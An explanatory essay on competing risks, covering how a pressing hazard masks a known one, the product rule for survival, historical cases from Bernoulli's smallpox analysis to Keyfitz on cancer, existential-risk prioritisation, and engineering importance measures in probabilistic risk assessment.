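# Ranking known risks that are hidden behind more pressing hazards

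## What it means for one hazard to mask another

A masked hazard is a known danger that does little or no harm at present because another danger, the pressing hazard, usually strikes first. Medical statisticians see this in patients who have two diseases but can die of only one, and reliability engineers see it in machines that stop for good when any one of several parts breaks. Both groups use the term "competing risks" for cases where a final event has several possible causes and the records show only the one that struck first. Masking makes ranking difficult because a list ordered by current harm puts a masked hazard near the bottom, and that position can become outdated as soon as someone fixes the pressing hazard.

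Suppose 100 rockets lift off and an engine fault destroys 90 of them during ascent. The other 10 reach space, but a heat shield defect that the engineers know about destroys half of them during reentry, so 5 return.

| What the engineers repair | Lost to the engine | Lost to the shield | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the shield | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Only the engine | 0 | 50 | 50 |
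| Both | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Repairing only the shield saves 5 more rockets, and repairing only the engine saves 45 more, so the engine is clearly the first priority. But repairing the engine raises the shield's toll from 5 rockets to 50, because more rockets survive ascent and reach re-entry. The shield is then the only remaining cause of loss, and repairing it would save 50 rockets instead of 5. The engine's toll, by contrast, overstates the benefit of repairing it. The fault destroyed 90 rockets, but the repair saves only 45 because the other 45 burn up at re-entry.

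### Two risks for one defect

The heat shield's risk can be correctly stated in two ways. Its observed risk is 5%, because the shield destroys 5 of every 100 rockets launched with the engine fault still present. Its underlying risk is 50%, because it would destroy 50 of every 100 rockets launched without that fault.

Statisticians have older names for these, crude risk and net risk. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) define both precisely in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*. They start from the competing event, any event that makes the event of interest impossible. For example, death from heart disease is a competing event for death from prostate cancer. The crude risk of death from prostate cancer is the probability of that death by a given date while men can still die of heart disease. The net risk is the probability of the same death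 by the same date if someone had "somehow eliminated competing events". Net risk is much harder to measure because nobody has observed a world without competing events.

Of the ten rockets that reached re-entry, five burned up. This 50% rate matches the underlying risk only because the example assumes that the engine fault is unrelated to the state of the shields. If one careless workshop had built both the worst engines and the worst shields, the rockets that got through ascent would have better shields than the rest of the fleet, and the underlying risk would be higher than 50%.

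Observed risk has another awkward property: it moves when the pressing hazard moves. Let the engine get worse, so that it destroys 98 rockets instead of 90. Two reach re-entry and one burns up, and the shield's observed risk has dropped from 5% to 1% with the same bad shield on every rocket. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) describes the same effect in cancer patients. When more of them die early of something else, the probability of observing a cancer death falls, although the hazard rate of the cancer has not changed. (A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a hazard strikes, given that nothing has struck yet.)

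Other causes of death often mask the danger of a cancer, and they mask more of it in older patients. *Monitoring Temporal Trends in Cancer Survival* compares two patients, one aged 50 and the other 80, whose cancer kills at the same rate. The older patient has a lower crude probability of dying from it because something else is more likely to kill them first. As a made-up example, suppose the cancer's hazard rate is 0.05 a year for both patients, and all other causes together have a rate of 0.005 a year for the younger one and 0.10 for the older. If the rates stay constant and the causes act independently, the observed risk of cancer death over ten years is about 38% for the younger patient and 26% for the older. The underlying risk, with no other causes of death, is about 39% for both. Other causes therefore hide almost none of the cancer's danger in the younger patient and about a third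 of it in the older one.

Observed risk is still the right number for some purposes. *Cancer outcomes research* suggests that the crude probability may be more useful in the clinic, since patients can also die of other things, but less useful for comparing groups whose other risks differ. Similarly, an engineer who wants to know how many heat shields will fail on next month's flights, with the old engines, should use 5%, but an engineer deciding what to work on while colleagues rebuild the engine needs the 50%, because the rebuilt engine will change every observed risk in the fleet.

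### When one hazard masks another

One hazard can mask another only if the loss is terminal, the pressing hazard tends to strike first, and the masked hazard remains once the pressing hazard is gone.

Losses that are not terminal add up. If a shop loses money to theft and to late deliveries, a theft on Monday does not prevent a late delivery on Tuesday, and ending the thefts does not change the cost of the late deliveries. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, contrast such losses with catastrophes that would end humanity: once one such catastrophe has happened, it matters much less which of the others also happen. The chance of getting past all of them is what matters. For independent hazards, it is the product of the chances of getting past each one, which in the rocket case is 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%.

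Engineers call a machine of this kind a series system, because it fails if any one part fails. *Objective Bayesian Inference for Repairable System Subject to Competing Risks* (2018) makes a useful distinction between "risks" before a failure and "causes" after it. So the heat shield is a risk to all 100 rockets and the cause of 5 losses. An accident investigator has a table of causes, which is a poor substitute for a table of risks.

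Sometimes the order of events determines which hazard strikes first. Ascent comes before re-entry, so the engine can mask the shield but not the reverse. With diseases, the order can vary. Either heart disease or cancer can kill a patient first, so each hides part of the other's danger, and the one with the higher hazard rate hides more.

The last condition is the easiest to overlook. Suppose that vibration from the faulty engine cracks the heat-shield tiles. Repairing the engine would then cure both faults, and the shield would pose no separate danger. Or suppose that the new engine is more powerful and the rocket comes home faster, so that the shield now fails more than half the time. The word "somehow" in the definition of net risk covers all of these cases, but they give different answers, so an underlying risk means little unless we specify how the pressing hazard is removed.

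### A partial match in practice

Starship, the large reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing, is a rough counterpart to the rocket example. In January and March 2025, two ships broke up after trouble during ascent. In May, a third completed its ascent but then began to spin, apparently because of fuel leaks. *SpaceX Starship rocket tumbles out of control after launch* (Dunn, 2025) reports that the company had wanted to test the heat shield on that flight during a controlled re-entry. Scientific American's *SpaceX’s Ninth Starship Test Flight Delivers Mixed Results* (2025) reports that a SpaceX spokesman conceded during the broadcast that the company would not get all the re-entry data it wanted.

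Astronomy's *SpaceX Starship Flight 10 viewed as roaring success* (2025) reports that failures before re-entry had kept SpaceX from completing its heat-shield experiments until Starship's tenth flight, in August 2025. For that flight, SpaceX deliberately removed some tiles and fitted metal ones in other places. The ship came down on target with parts of its flaps burned through. The Space Review's *Back in the win column* (2025) quotes the company's director of Starship flight reliability, who wrote afterwards that "we finally got the reentry data".

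Once Starship's ascent worked, attention moved to the heat shield, as the example would suggest. In July 2026, after another successful launch, AIAA's *Starship Heat Shield Tech is Not Viable for Rapid Reuse, Say Experts* (2026) reported experts' view that one issue, probably the key one for Starship's future, remained unresolved.

The match is only partial, though. In November 2026 the launch tower caught a Starship returning from 22 hours in orbit, so the shield had worked. Ya Libnan's *SpaceX Starship returns to landing pad from orbit* (2026) describes the remaining problem as reuse, since SpaceX wants tiles that need little or no refurbishment between flights. That problem affects cost and pace, whereas the invented shield loses rockets. SpaceX also knew something about the shield's behaviour before August 2025, because ships had reached the ocean intact in 2024 and it had seen gouges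 on earlier flights. The failures of early 2025 mostly delayed knowledge of how the newer ship and its experimental tiles would cope with the heat.

### What masking is not

People often confuse a masked hazard with a hidden failure, a fault in a backup or protective part that matters only once something else fails. Reliabilityweb, a site for maintenance engineers, gives the example of a boiler that normally runs below 180 pounds per square inch and has a safety valve meant to open above 200. If the valve is stuck, nobody notices at normal pressure, because the valve would be closed anyway. The fault is discovered only when the pressure climbs too high, and the boiler may then explode. The process-safety glossary of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers likewise describes a failure that can lie dormant until a thorough diagnostic test finds it, and airlines schedule inspections to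 catch such faults in aircraft backup systems.

The stuck valve and the bad heat shield are easy to confuse because both do no harm for a long time. The valve is a hidden failure, which does harm only when another fault occurs, so it stops mattering if an engineer makes sure that the boiler can never overheat. The shield is a masked hazard, which does harm only when the other fault is absent. Making sure that the rocket engine can never fail therefore makes the bad shield matter ten times as much.

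Existing definitions of masking don't match the sense needed here. Electropedia's *fault masking* (2015), an entry in the international electrical vocabulary, defines the term as a condition in which one fault prevents the detection of another. But in the rocket case, the engineers have already found the shield defect, and the engine prevents the loss that the defect would cause. "Masked" has another sense in survival statistics, where *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026) uses "masked causes" for failures whose cause is missing from the record, such as a death with no known cause on file.

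An unknown hazard also differs from a masked one. Suppose a family drinks for years from a well that contains arsenic, and nobody has ever tested the water. No other hazard stands in the way, and the arsenic may be harming them the whole time. They could learn of the danger by having the water tested. A masked hazard is already known by definition, so discovering it again would change nothing.

A masked hazard also differs from a danger that people know of but underrate. A driver may know that tired people crash, yet set off at midnight after a long day because he thinks the chance is negligible. He could correct his estimate from accident statistics, at least in principle, because tired drivers' crashes get recorded. Records offer no such correction for a masked hazard. The engineer who says that the heat shield destroys 5% of rockets is right, and the recorded losses support her. She makes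 a mistake if she then applies the 5% to a fleet with new engines.

These categories can overlap. People may well underrate a masked hazard and use the low observed figure to justify doing so. But the remedies differ: a test for the valve or the well, better statistics for the driver, and, for the shield, an estimate of a hazard that would appear only after most of the present fleet has been lost.

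### What a decision-maker has to settle

Someone who knows of a masked hazard has to work out how large it is, what removing it is worth, and when to start removing it.

The size of a masked risk is hard to estimate because the more pressing hazard destroys the evidence. *Generic solution of the heterogeneity-induced competing risk problem in survival analysis* (2013) recounts a theorem that for any pattern of linked hazards, there is a pattern of independent ones that would produce the same hazard rate for each recorded cause. We therefore cannot separate the risks using survival records alone. In the rocket fleet, the shields on ninety rockets were never tested, so the loss records are consistent with any underlying risk from 5%, if all ninety shields were sound, to 95%, if all were bad. Only outside knowledge, such as the results of a furnace test on the tiles, can narrow the range.

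The value of removing one hazard depends on the other hazards present. Repairing the shield saves 5 rockets per hundred before the engine is repaired and 50 after. The general formulas do little more than weight a repair by the chance of surviving the other hazards. A decision-maker therefore needs to judge whether anyone will fix the engine, and how soon.

Repairs take time, so it matters when each one starts. Suppose the fleet flies 100 rockets a year, the engine repair takes one year and a new heat shield takes four. If work on the shield starts only when the engine is ready, the fleet flies for four years with good engines and bad shields and loses 200 rockets in that time. Starting both jobs together cuts this to three years and 150 rockets. However, the engine repair may fail, in which case the new shield saves only 5 rockets a year, or the new engine may change the conditions of re-entry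 so much that the shield team has to start again.

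## What it is worth to remove one hazard while another remains

In the rocket example, the overall chance of survival was the product of the chances of surviving each hazard. This rule holds for any independent terminal hazards, and it also shows what a partial improvement is worth. If two hazards have survival probabilities s₁ and s₂, raising the first by x changes overall survival from s₁ × s₂ to (s₁ + x) × s₂, a gain of x × s₂. With more hazards, the gain is x multiplied by the survival probabilities of all the others.

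That multiplier is one minus the background risk, which is all the risk that would remain if the hazard under discussion were gone. Reducing the risk from one hazard by ten percentage points therefore raises the overall chance of survival by nine points when the background risk is 10%, and by one point when it is 90%.

### A small risk beside a large one

Suppose a project faces one hazard that would destroy it with a probability of 10% and another with a probability of 90%. It survives both with a probability of 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. Removing the 10% risk first raises survival from 9% to 10%, a gain of one percentage point. If someone has already removed the 90% risk, the same work raises survival from 90% to 100%, a gain of ten percentage points.

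Removing the 90% risk gains 81 percentage points if it is done first and 90 if it is done second. At the outset, this risk is nine times the size of the 10% risk, but removing it gains 81 times as much. Removing both risks gains 91 points, nine more than the sum of the gains from removing each alone (81 and 1). Those nine points are the 9% of cases in which both hazards would have struck, where removing only one saves nothing. They count towards whichever risk is removed second, so the order of removal matters when two teams compare their results.

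In a summary of the experiments he ran with Zhu and Griffiths, the philosopher Adam Elga gives an example of two hazards with survival probabilities of 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% by five points to 9% is worth more than raising the 40% by forty points to 80%, because the first change makes the overall chance of survival 3.6% (9% × 40%) and the second makes it 3.2% (4% × 80%). Elga refers readers to Appendix D of *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord's book on existential risk, for how the value of reducing a risk depends on the starting probabilities.

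The result looks less odd in proportions than in points. Going from 4% to 9% more than doubles one survival probability, while going from 40% to 80% exactly doubles the other. Doubling any one factor doubles the product, so equal proportional improvements are worth the same whichever hazard they concern. A masked hazard is a poor target at first because it leaves so little room for proportional improvement. A survival probability of 90% can rise by only a ninth, but one of 10% can rise tenfold. (How to divide a budget is a further question, since it also depends on what each improvement costs.)

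### Hazards that act year after year

Many hazards last as long as the thing they threaten, so we describe them with hazard rates rather than the single probability that suits a rocket flight. If two independent hazards have constant rates of 10% and 2% a year, their combined rate is 12% a year. The chance of surviving t years is then e^(−0.12t), which is again the product of the chances of surviving each hazard alone, e^(−0.10t) × e^(−0.02t). The average survival time is one divided by the combined rate, or 8.3 years.

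Removing the smaller hazard extends that average to 10 years, while removing the larger one extends it to 50. Removing the larger hazard also increases the value of reducing the smaller one by more than in the one-off case. Halving the smaller hazard's rate adds about nine months to the average while the larger hazard remains, but 50 years once it is gone, raising the average from 50 to 100. For small cuts, the gain is roughly the cut divided by the square of the total rate, so bringing the total down from 12% to 2% makes each further cut about 36 times as valuable.

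Much also depends on the period the decision-maker cares about. For the same two hazards, the table compares the underlying risk of the smaller one with the gain from removing it while the larger one remains.

| Period | Underlying risk of the smaller hazard | Points of survival gained by removing it now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0% | 1.8 |
| 10 years | 18.1% | 6.7 |
| 30 years | 45.1% | 2.2 |

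Over one year, the larger hazard masks about a tenth of the value of removing the smaller one. Over thirty years, it masks about 95%, so someone planning that far ahead gains very little by removing the smaller hazard unless somebody also deals with the larger one.

### Bernoulli and smallpox

The calculation is much older than reliability engineering. In the eighteenth century, physicians could protect people from smallpox by inoculation, deliberately infecting them with material from a patient's pustule. This usually caused a mild illness followed by lifelong immunity, but it sometimes killed. In 1760, the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli sent the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris a calculation of what a generation would gain if it were free of smallpox. *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004) pairs a translation of his paper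 with a modern introduction.

Bernoulli began with the astronomer Edmund Halley's life table for Breslau. Of 1,300 newborns, 1,000 reached the age of one and 565 reached 25. He assumed that each year smallpox infected one in eight of the people who had not yet had it and killed one in eight of those it infected. This gave 17 smallpox deaths in the first year of life. He added those 17 children back, making 1,017 survivors at age one, and then applied the death rate from all other diseases to the larger group. In Halley's table, those diseases killed 133 of 1,000 children in the second year, so they would kill about 135 of 1,017.

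Repeating this step for every year of age, Bernoulli found that 644 of the 1,300 would reach 25. Life expectancy at birth would rise from 26 years and 7 months to 29 years and 9 months. He also calculated that if inoculation itself killed one child in 200, life expectancy would still be 29 years and 7 months.

The two extra deaths in the second year come from hazards that smallpox had hidden. On Bernoulli's figures, smallpox would have killed about 98 of the original 1,300 by the age of 24. Removing it leaves only about 80 more alive at that age, because other diseases kill the other 18 or so.

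Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002), in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*, rewrite the model in modern notation, which makes the product rule easier to see. The chance of reaching any given age equals the chance of reaching it without smallpox, multiplied by a factor that depends only on smallpox. For adults this factor is close to 7/8, since nearly everyone catches smallpox by adulthood and it kills one in eight of those who catch it. Bernoulli concluded that if 7,000 people in Paris reached age twenty each year, about 8,000 would do so without smallpox.

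His method works only for diseases that people catch once. Jean le Rond d'Alembert devised a more general method. It divides the number of deaths from a disease at each age by the number of people still alive at that age to get the disease's hazard rate, then subtracts that rate from the total. According to Dietz and Heesterbeek, later work used this method to calculate life tables without cancer, tuberculosis or heart disease. Both methods assume that the disease is independent of all the others. Dietz and Heesterbeek call this the key assumption and think it needs modification.

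### Why a cure for cancer would add so few years

Smallpox caused about one death in thirteen, and on Bernoulli's figures its removal would have made the average life 12% longer. Two centuries later, the demographer Nathan Keyfitz looked at the same question for cancer, which caused nearly 18% of American deaths. In *What Difference Would It Make if Cancer Were Eradicated?* (1977), he used the death rates of 1964 to estimate that removing cancer would add only 2.265 years, or about 3%, to the average life of American men.

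The age of the victims explains most of the contrast. Smallpox killed mainly children, and a child who escaped it could expect several more decades. Cancer kills mainly older people, many of whom would otherwise soon die of heart disease.

The value of a cure for cancer depends on how long the people it saves would live before another cause killed them. Keyfitz described two opposite arguments that leave this out. One is that the cure would reduce deaths by 18%, because cancer causes 18% of deaths. The other is that it would not reduce deaths at all, because everyone dies of something and the people saved from cancer would die of heart disease instead. Keyfitz named this conflict the Taeuber paradox, after Conrad Taeuber, who had drawn attention to it.

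The first argument is nearly right for a short period. Keyfitz imagined that doctors could prevent all 30,000 cancer deaths expected in the coming month. If the people they saved were otherwise in average health for their age, only about 24 would die of something else that month. Deaths from other causes offset more of the gain later, as more survivors reach the ages at which heart disease is common. A one-year evaluation of a new treatment could therefore show a large drop in deaths but give little idea of the eventual gain in life expectancy.

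To measure small improvements, Keyfitz used a number called H, the percentage by which life expectancy rises when every death rate falls by 1%. It comes from the survival curve l(a), the share of newborns who reach age a. Life expectancy at birth is the area under this curve. If someone multiplies every death rate by 1 + δ, the curve becomes l(a) raised to the power 1 + δ. For a small δ, this is approximately l(a) + δ × l(a) × ln l(a). Adding up over all ages gives a new life expectancy of about 1 − δH times the old one, where

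H = −∫ l(a) ln l(a) da ÷ ∫ l(a) da.

A 1% improvement means that δ is −0.01, and life expectancy then rises by H per cent.

If the death rate were the same at every age, H would be 1, and cutting the rate by 1% would raise life expectancy by about 1%. If everyone died on the same birthday, H would be 0. Keyfitz calculated that H was about 0.21 for American men in 1964 and 0.16 for women.

The blogger dynomight, in *Life with hazard ratios*, explains these extremes with Russian roulette. In one imaginary population, people play once a day from birth, with two bullets in a gun of 54,786 chambers, and live 75 years on average. Taking out one bullet doubles their life expectancy. In another, nobody plays until age 75, when everyone starts playing daily with two bullets in six chambers. Taking out one bullet halves the risk here too, but adds only about three days of life. Real people fall between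 the two. For American men, with a life expectancy of 75.8 years, dynomight puts H at 0.17. A 10% cut in all death rates would give them about 1.3 more years, whereas a naive calculation gives 7.6.

### Adding up the gains from several causes

Keyfitz also wanted a measure that would add up across causes, which the gains from complete cures do not. Removing two kinds of cancer in separate calculations and adding the gains gives a different answer from removing both in one calculation, because some people would have died of the second disease after escaping the first. The same effect left nine points unaccounted for in the case of the 10% and 90% risks.

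Small improvements do add up, and the product rule shows why. If the causes are independent, the survival curve is the product of the curves that each cause would produce alone. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Replacing ln l(a) in the formula for H with the logarithm of one cause's own curve therefore gives that cause's share, and the shares sum exactly to H. Keyfitz's figures for American men include the following:

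| Cause of death | H in 1930 | H in 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis of the lungs | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| Influenza, pneumonia and bronchitis | 0.037 | 0.008 |
| Cancer and other tumours | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| Heart, circulatory and kidney disease | 0.064 | 0.084 |
| All causes | 0.327 | 0.207 |

In 1930, a 1% cut in tuberculosis deaths was worth about as much to men as a 1% cut in cancer deaths. By 1964, the cut in cancer deaths was worth 25 times as much. Most of that change comes from the near disappearance of tuberculosis, but the value of reducing cancer also rose by about 60%. We'd expect this rise if infections had masked part of the cancer risk. The evidence is weak, though, because a higher cancer rate among men would have had the same effect, and for women the value of reducing cancer barely changed, from 0.029 to 0.031.

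The bottom row shows the value of a general improvement falling, which seems to contradict the product rule that removing one hazard makes removing the next more valuable. Keyfitz explains that medicine had already dealt with many of the causes that killed people long before anything else would have. The remaining causes "crowd one on the other", so each discovery adds less life than past discoveries did. The product rule instead compares the value of the same cure before and after another hazard is removed. A cure for cancer would add more years after a cure for heart disease than before it, even if neither cure could match the gain from ending childhood infections. Late-life diseases mask one another, so the largest gain comes from removing several of them together.

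In *Cause-specific measures of life years lost*, Andersen, Canudas-Romo and Keiding calculate the years of life lost to each cause from the cumulative incidence of death, which is the observed risk of dying from that cause by a given age. These losses sum to the total without any assumption that the causes are independent. But the measure divides the present loss among causes and does not predict what a cure would gain, just as the engine's toll in the rocket example overstated the benefit of repairing it. A research funder choosing between cures therefore still has to assume something about how the diseases are related.

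### A hazard that shrinks and costs more

A hazard can become more important even as it declines. *An integrated approach to cause-of-death analysis*, by Beltran-Sanchez, Preston and Canudas-Romo, found this for cancer in the United States between 1970 and 2000. Cancer mortality fell, which helped to raise life expectancy, yet cancer was responsible for more lost years of life in 2000 than in 1970.

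The two findings come from different comparisons. One measures how much of the rise in life expectancy between 1970 and 2000 was due to lower cancer mortality. The other measures how much longer people would have lived if cancer were removed from the life table of a single year.

Removing a hazard can add more years of life after that hazard has become less dangerous, if other hazards have also declined. Suppose, using invented rates, that cancer has a constant hazard rate of 2% a year and all other causes together have a rate of 10%. The average life lasts 8.3 years and would last 10 without cancer, so removing cancer would add 1.7 years. Later, the cancer rate drops to 1.5% and the rate for everything else drops to 5%. The average life now lasts 15.4 years and would last 20 without cancer. Removing cancer would add 4.6 years, nearly three times as many as before, although its hazard rate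 is a quarter lower.

Progress against other causes can therefore move a hazard up the list even as the hazard itself shrinks. A health ministry that tracked only the cancer death rate would see it fall steadily and might move its researchers elsewhere just as their work was becoming more valuable. The same applies to old age in general. Lowering mortality after 60 does a great deal for life expectancy today, but as dynomight points out, it would have done little for prehistoric bands, because most of their members died younger.

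### Losses that leave something behind

Losses that are not terminal add up, as the shop's did, but the benefits of preventing them may not, because how much people mind one loss can depend on what else they have lost. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck ask what share of its consumption a society would permanently give up to prevent one of several disasters that would reduce that consumption. They find that the society should give up more to avert a climate catastrophe when other catastrophes are also possible. The others would make people poorer on average, and poorer people benefit more from each unit of consumption they keep, just as a family that has lost its savings in a flood suffers more from a burglary than a rich family does.

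Masking occurs when background risk lowers the value of removing a terminal hazard, because the target may not survive to benefit. In Martin and Pindyck's setting, background risk instead raises the value of preventing a disaster, because the survivors may be in greater need. So before discounting for masking, a decision-maker has to establish whether the pressing hazard would kill everyone or leave survivors worse off. Many hazards can do either. If a pandemic killed 5% of a population, other precautions would become more urgent for the rest, but they would be pointless if the pandemic killed everyone.

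### Hazards with a common cause

Independence matters as much as finality. If 100 identical projects face the 10% and 90% risks from the earlier example, the smaller hazard would destroy 10 and the larger would destroy 90. Removing the smaller hazard first saves none of the 10 if they are all among the 90, and all of them if they are the 10 that the larger hazard would spare. The product rule's answer of 1 lies between these limits. Once the larger hazard is gone, removing the smaller one saves 10 in every case. The value of removing the smaller hazard while the larger one remains therefore depends on how the two overlap, which cannot be determined from loss records alone.

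Keyfitz expected people prone to one disease to be prone to others. People who get cancer, for example, are probably frailer than others of the same age, so those saved by a cure would be more likely to die soon of heart disease. He therefore regarded his figures as an upper limit on the benefit of removing a cause of death.

The error can also go the other way. If a disease weakens its survivors, removing it also lowers their risk of dying from other causes. Bernoulli's method would then understate the benefit of ending smallpox, because he applied the old death rates for other diseases to a population without smallpox.

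Keyfitz also questioned the list of causes itself, since cancer and heart disease may both be effects of ageing. If so, curing one would make little difference, and researchers should work on ageing instead. Similarly, if the two risks share a cause, repairing it could gain all 91 points at once, and nobody would need to choose which hazard to remove first. It's worth looking for such a cause before ranking the risks.

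### When all the risks are small

If every risk is small, the discount for masking almost vanishes. Vasco Grilo made this objection to Elga on the Effective Altruism Forum. One example in the experiments involved three catastrophes with probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves humanity a 0.08% chance of survival. Grilo thought the real chance of avoiding extinction in the near term was close to 100%, so he argued that we can add up the reductions in each risk. Setting aside diminishing returns, he would spend all the money wherever it cut the risk of extinction most per dollar.

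Elga agreed that the effect matters very little when all the risks are close to zero, and noted that Ord makes the same point in Appendix D. Grilo replied that 10% is low enough. With two risks of at most 10% each, either risk lowers the value of reducing the other by at most 10%, so adding the reductions gives nearly the right answer.

To quantify the disagreement, Elga compared the same small improvement against either of two risks. The gain from reducing one risk is proportional to the probability of surviving the other. If the survival probabilities are 90% and 99%, improving the lower one raises overall survival by 10% more than the same improvement to the higher one. If the lower probability is 80% instead, the difference is about 24%. Elga concluded that the starting probability matters somewhat, but that Grilo was right to call the difference modest when each survival probability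 is above 90%.

For two risks, a difference of 10% matters little. It is smaller than the uncertainty in most estimates of rare disasters, and it could hardly change a ranking in which one project costs five times as much as another. A hazard is therefore masked in the strong sense only if the pressing hazard is large. Someone who puts the total risk from everything else at 5% cannot justify postponing work on a known danger by arguing that something else would happen first.

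But the condition has to hold for all the other risks combined, and over the whole period of interest. A pressing hazard with a rate of only 1% a year leaves a 37% chance of surviving a century, so removing a danger that could strike only at the end of that century adds just 37% as much to overall survival as it would without the hazard. Many small risks together can have the same effect. With ten independent risks of 10% each, removing the first adds 3.9 percentage points to overall survival, while removing the last adds ten.

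## How engineers rank the parts of a system by their contribution to failure

The product rule needs a survival probability for each hazard, but a large machine has thousands of parts that can fail in combination. For such machines, engineers build a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that lists accident sequences, gives each a probability and adds up the probabilities. The nuclear industry relies on PRAs, and NASA built several for the Space Shuttle. Engineers can change the reliability of one part in the model and recalculate the total risk to see how much it depends on that part.

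### How a PRA builds its total

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a nuclear plant starts from initiating events, such as a burst pipe or the loss of electricity from the grid. For each one, analysts draw an event tree of what could happen next, with branches for whether the backup generators start and whether the pumps run. Some branches end in damage to the reactor core. The analysts then draw fault trees, which trace each failure back to possible causes, such as a flat starter battery or an operator's mistake.

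A computer uses these trees to find the minimal cut sets, which are combinations of failures just sufficient to cause the accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses grid power once in 50 years and has two generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, this cut set has a frequency of 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.01, or two in a million a year. A pipe that bursts once in 10,000 years, combined with a pump that fails one time in 100, adds another one in a million. Adding the frequencies of all the cut sets gives the core damage frequency. The sum is slightly too high because two cut sets can occur together, but the error is negligible when each is this rare.

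Analysts have to simplify such models to keep them manageable. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the usual methods. Analysts group similar initiating events and leave out hazards that cannot occur at the site, such as an avalanche in a desert. They also drop every cut set whose frequency is below a chosen cut-off, for instance one in a billion a year.

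A cut-off can remove combinations that matter. Drouin and colleagues give the example of two valves in parallel, where the system fails only if neither valve opens. The average estimate of each valve's failure probability is 0.0015, and squaring it gives about 2.3 in a million. But engineers estimate both probabilities from the same records, so if this type of valve is more likely to fail than they think, both valves are. Allowing for this raises the average for the pair to 6 in a million, 2.7 times as high. An analyst who multiplies the averages could therefore discard a combination that belongs in the model.

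### Four importance measures

Engineers rank components using importance measures, which measure how much the total risk depends on each component. They calculate the four common ones from the total risk now (R), the total risk if the component never failed (R₀), and the total risk if it were certain to fail (R₁).

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | R₁ − R₀ | How much does the total change for each unit of change in the part's failure probability? |
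| Fussell-Vesely importance | (R − R₀) ÷ R | What share of the total would disappear if the part were perfect? |
| Risk reduction worth | R ÷ R₀ | By what factor would the total fall if the part were perfect? |
| Risk achievement worth | R₁ ÷ R | By what factor would the total rise if the part failed? |

Fussell-Vesely importance and risk reduction worth always rank parts in the same order, since both depend only on R and R₀. (Engineers often calculate Fussell-Vesely importance from the cut sets that contain the part, which gives nearly the same answer when failures are rare.)

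In a simple example, a system fails if either of two independent parts, A and D, fails. A fails with a probability of 0.1 and D with a probability of 0.001, so the system's failure probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.999, or 0.1009. If engineers reduce A's failure probability to 0.0001 and leave D unchanged, the system's failure probability drops to 0.0011.

| | A before | D before | A after | D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
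| Failure probability | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Birnbaum importance | 0.999 | 0.900 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 0.990 | 0.009 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| Risk reduction worth | 100.9 | 1.009 | 1.10 | 11.0 |
| Risk achievement worth | 9.9 | 9.9 | 909 | 909 |

Before the improvement, D looks negligible by its risk reduction worth, because a perfect D would lower the total by less than 1%. Afterwards, a perfect D would cut the total by a factor of 11. If a and d are the failure probabilities of A and D, D's risk reduction worth is 1 + d(1 − a)/a. For small probabilities this is close to 1 + d/a, so it depends on how likely D is to fail relative to A.

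On risk achievement worth, however, A and D tie at 9.9, because the system is certain to fail if either part does. In a system with no backups, every part ties on this measure, regardless of its reliability. The measure therefore doesn't show a designer which part to improve next, and risk reduction worth is better for that. It is useful for deciding which parts to protect, because it shows a maintenance manager how dangerous it would be to let a part fail.

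Birnbaum importance is the best guide to masking. For D it equals 1 − a, the chance that A doesn't fail, which is the multiplier from the product rule. It rises only from 0.9 to 0.9999 when engineers improve A. Removing D's risk would therefore have reduced total risk by almost as much before the improvement (0.09 percentage points) as after it (0.1 percentage points). A hid only a tenth of D's harm, and D ranked low because A was so much worse.

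The heat shield's Birnbaum importance, by contrast, rises from 0.1 to 1 when engineers repair the engine. Its risk reduction worth before that repair is 1.06, close to D's 1.009. A low risk reduction worth can therefore mean either that a hazard is masked or merely that another hazard is larger, and engineers need the Birnbaum importance to tell which.

All four measures assess a part on the assumption that the rest of the system stays as it is. An engineer who expects colleagues to repair A should recalculate the measures with A repaired. This takes little extra work once the PRA exists, and it shows early which parts will be the next priorities.

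### Scores that multiply severity by likelihood

Many teams have no probabilistic risk assessment and rank defects with a simple score. *Risk Priority Number* (Hayes, Cohen and Ferguson, 2014) explains one such score for software teams deciding which defects to fix first. The risk priority number is severity × occurrence × detection. Severity rates the harm, occurrence rates how often the defect appears and how long recovery takes, and detection rates how hard the defect is to notice.

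Hayes and colleagues apply a weighted version to 30 invented defect reports. Fixes for the five highest-scoring defects fit into one software release and remove about 40% of the combined score. Adding scores is reasonable for defects that interrupt work only temporarily, because those losses add up.

Terminal hazards are hard to score because the score has no term for the other hazards. A heat shield fault is as severe as an engine fault, since either destroys the rocket, but no single occurrence rating for the shield is right both now and after the engine is fixed. A rating based on the observed risk of 5% will make the score too low once the engine works, while one based on the underlying risk of 50% overstates the current benefit of repairing the shield tenfold.

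The detection rating makes this worse. On the scale Hayes and colleagues use, the lowest rating goes to problems that trigger an alert or crash the system, and the highest to problems that users can't detect in normal operation. A rocket burning up at re-entry would be obvious, so the shield would get the lowest rating and move further down the list.

A severity-times-likelihood list would still put D above A once someone had rescored A, but it can't show how the value of one repair depends on another. It would give D the same score before and after the improvement to A. The heat shield's score would also stay the same, even though its repair becomes ten times as valuable.

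### When cautious assumptions hide a risk

Engineers who are unsure of a number usually choose a pessimistic one. This makes sense when they want to know whether a plant is safe enough, because the true risk is probably lower than the calculated one. But it can distort a ranking. Suppose that A's true failure probability is 0.0001 and that engineers, for lack of data, enter 0.1. D's calculated risk reduction worth would be 1.009 instead of the correct 11. The plant's managers might then spend money on A, which is already the more reliable part.

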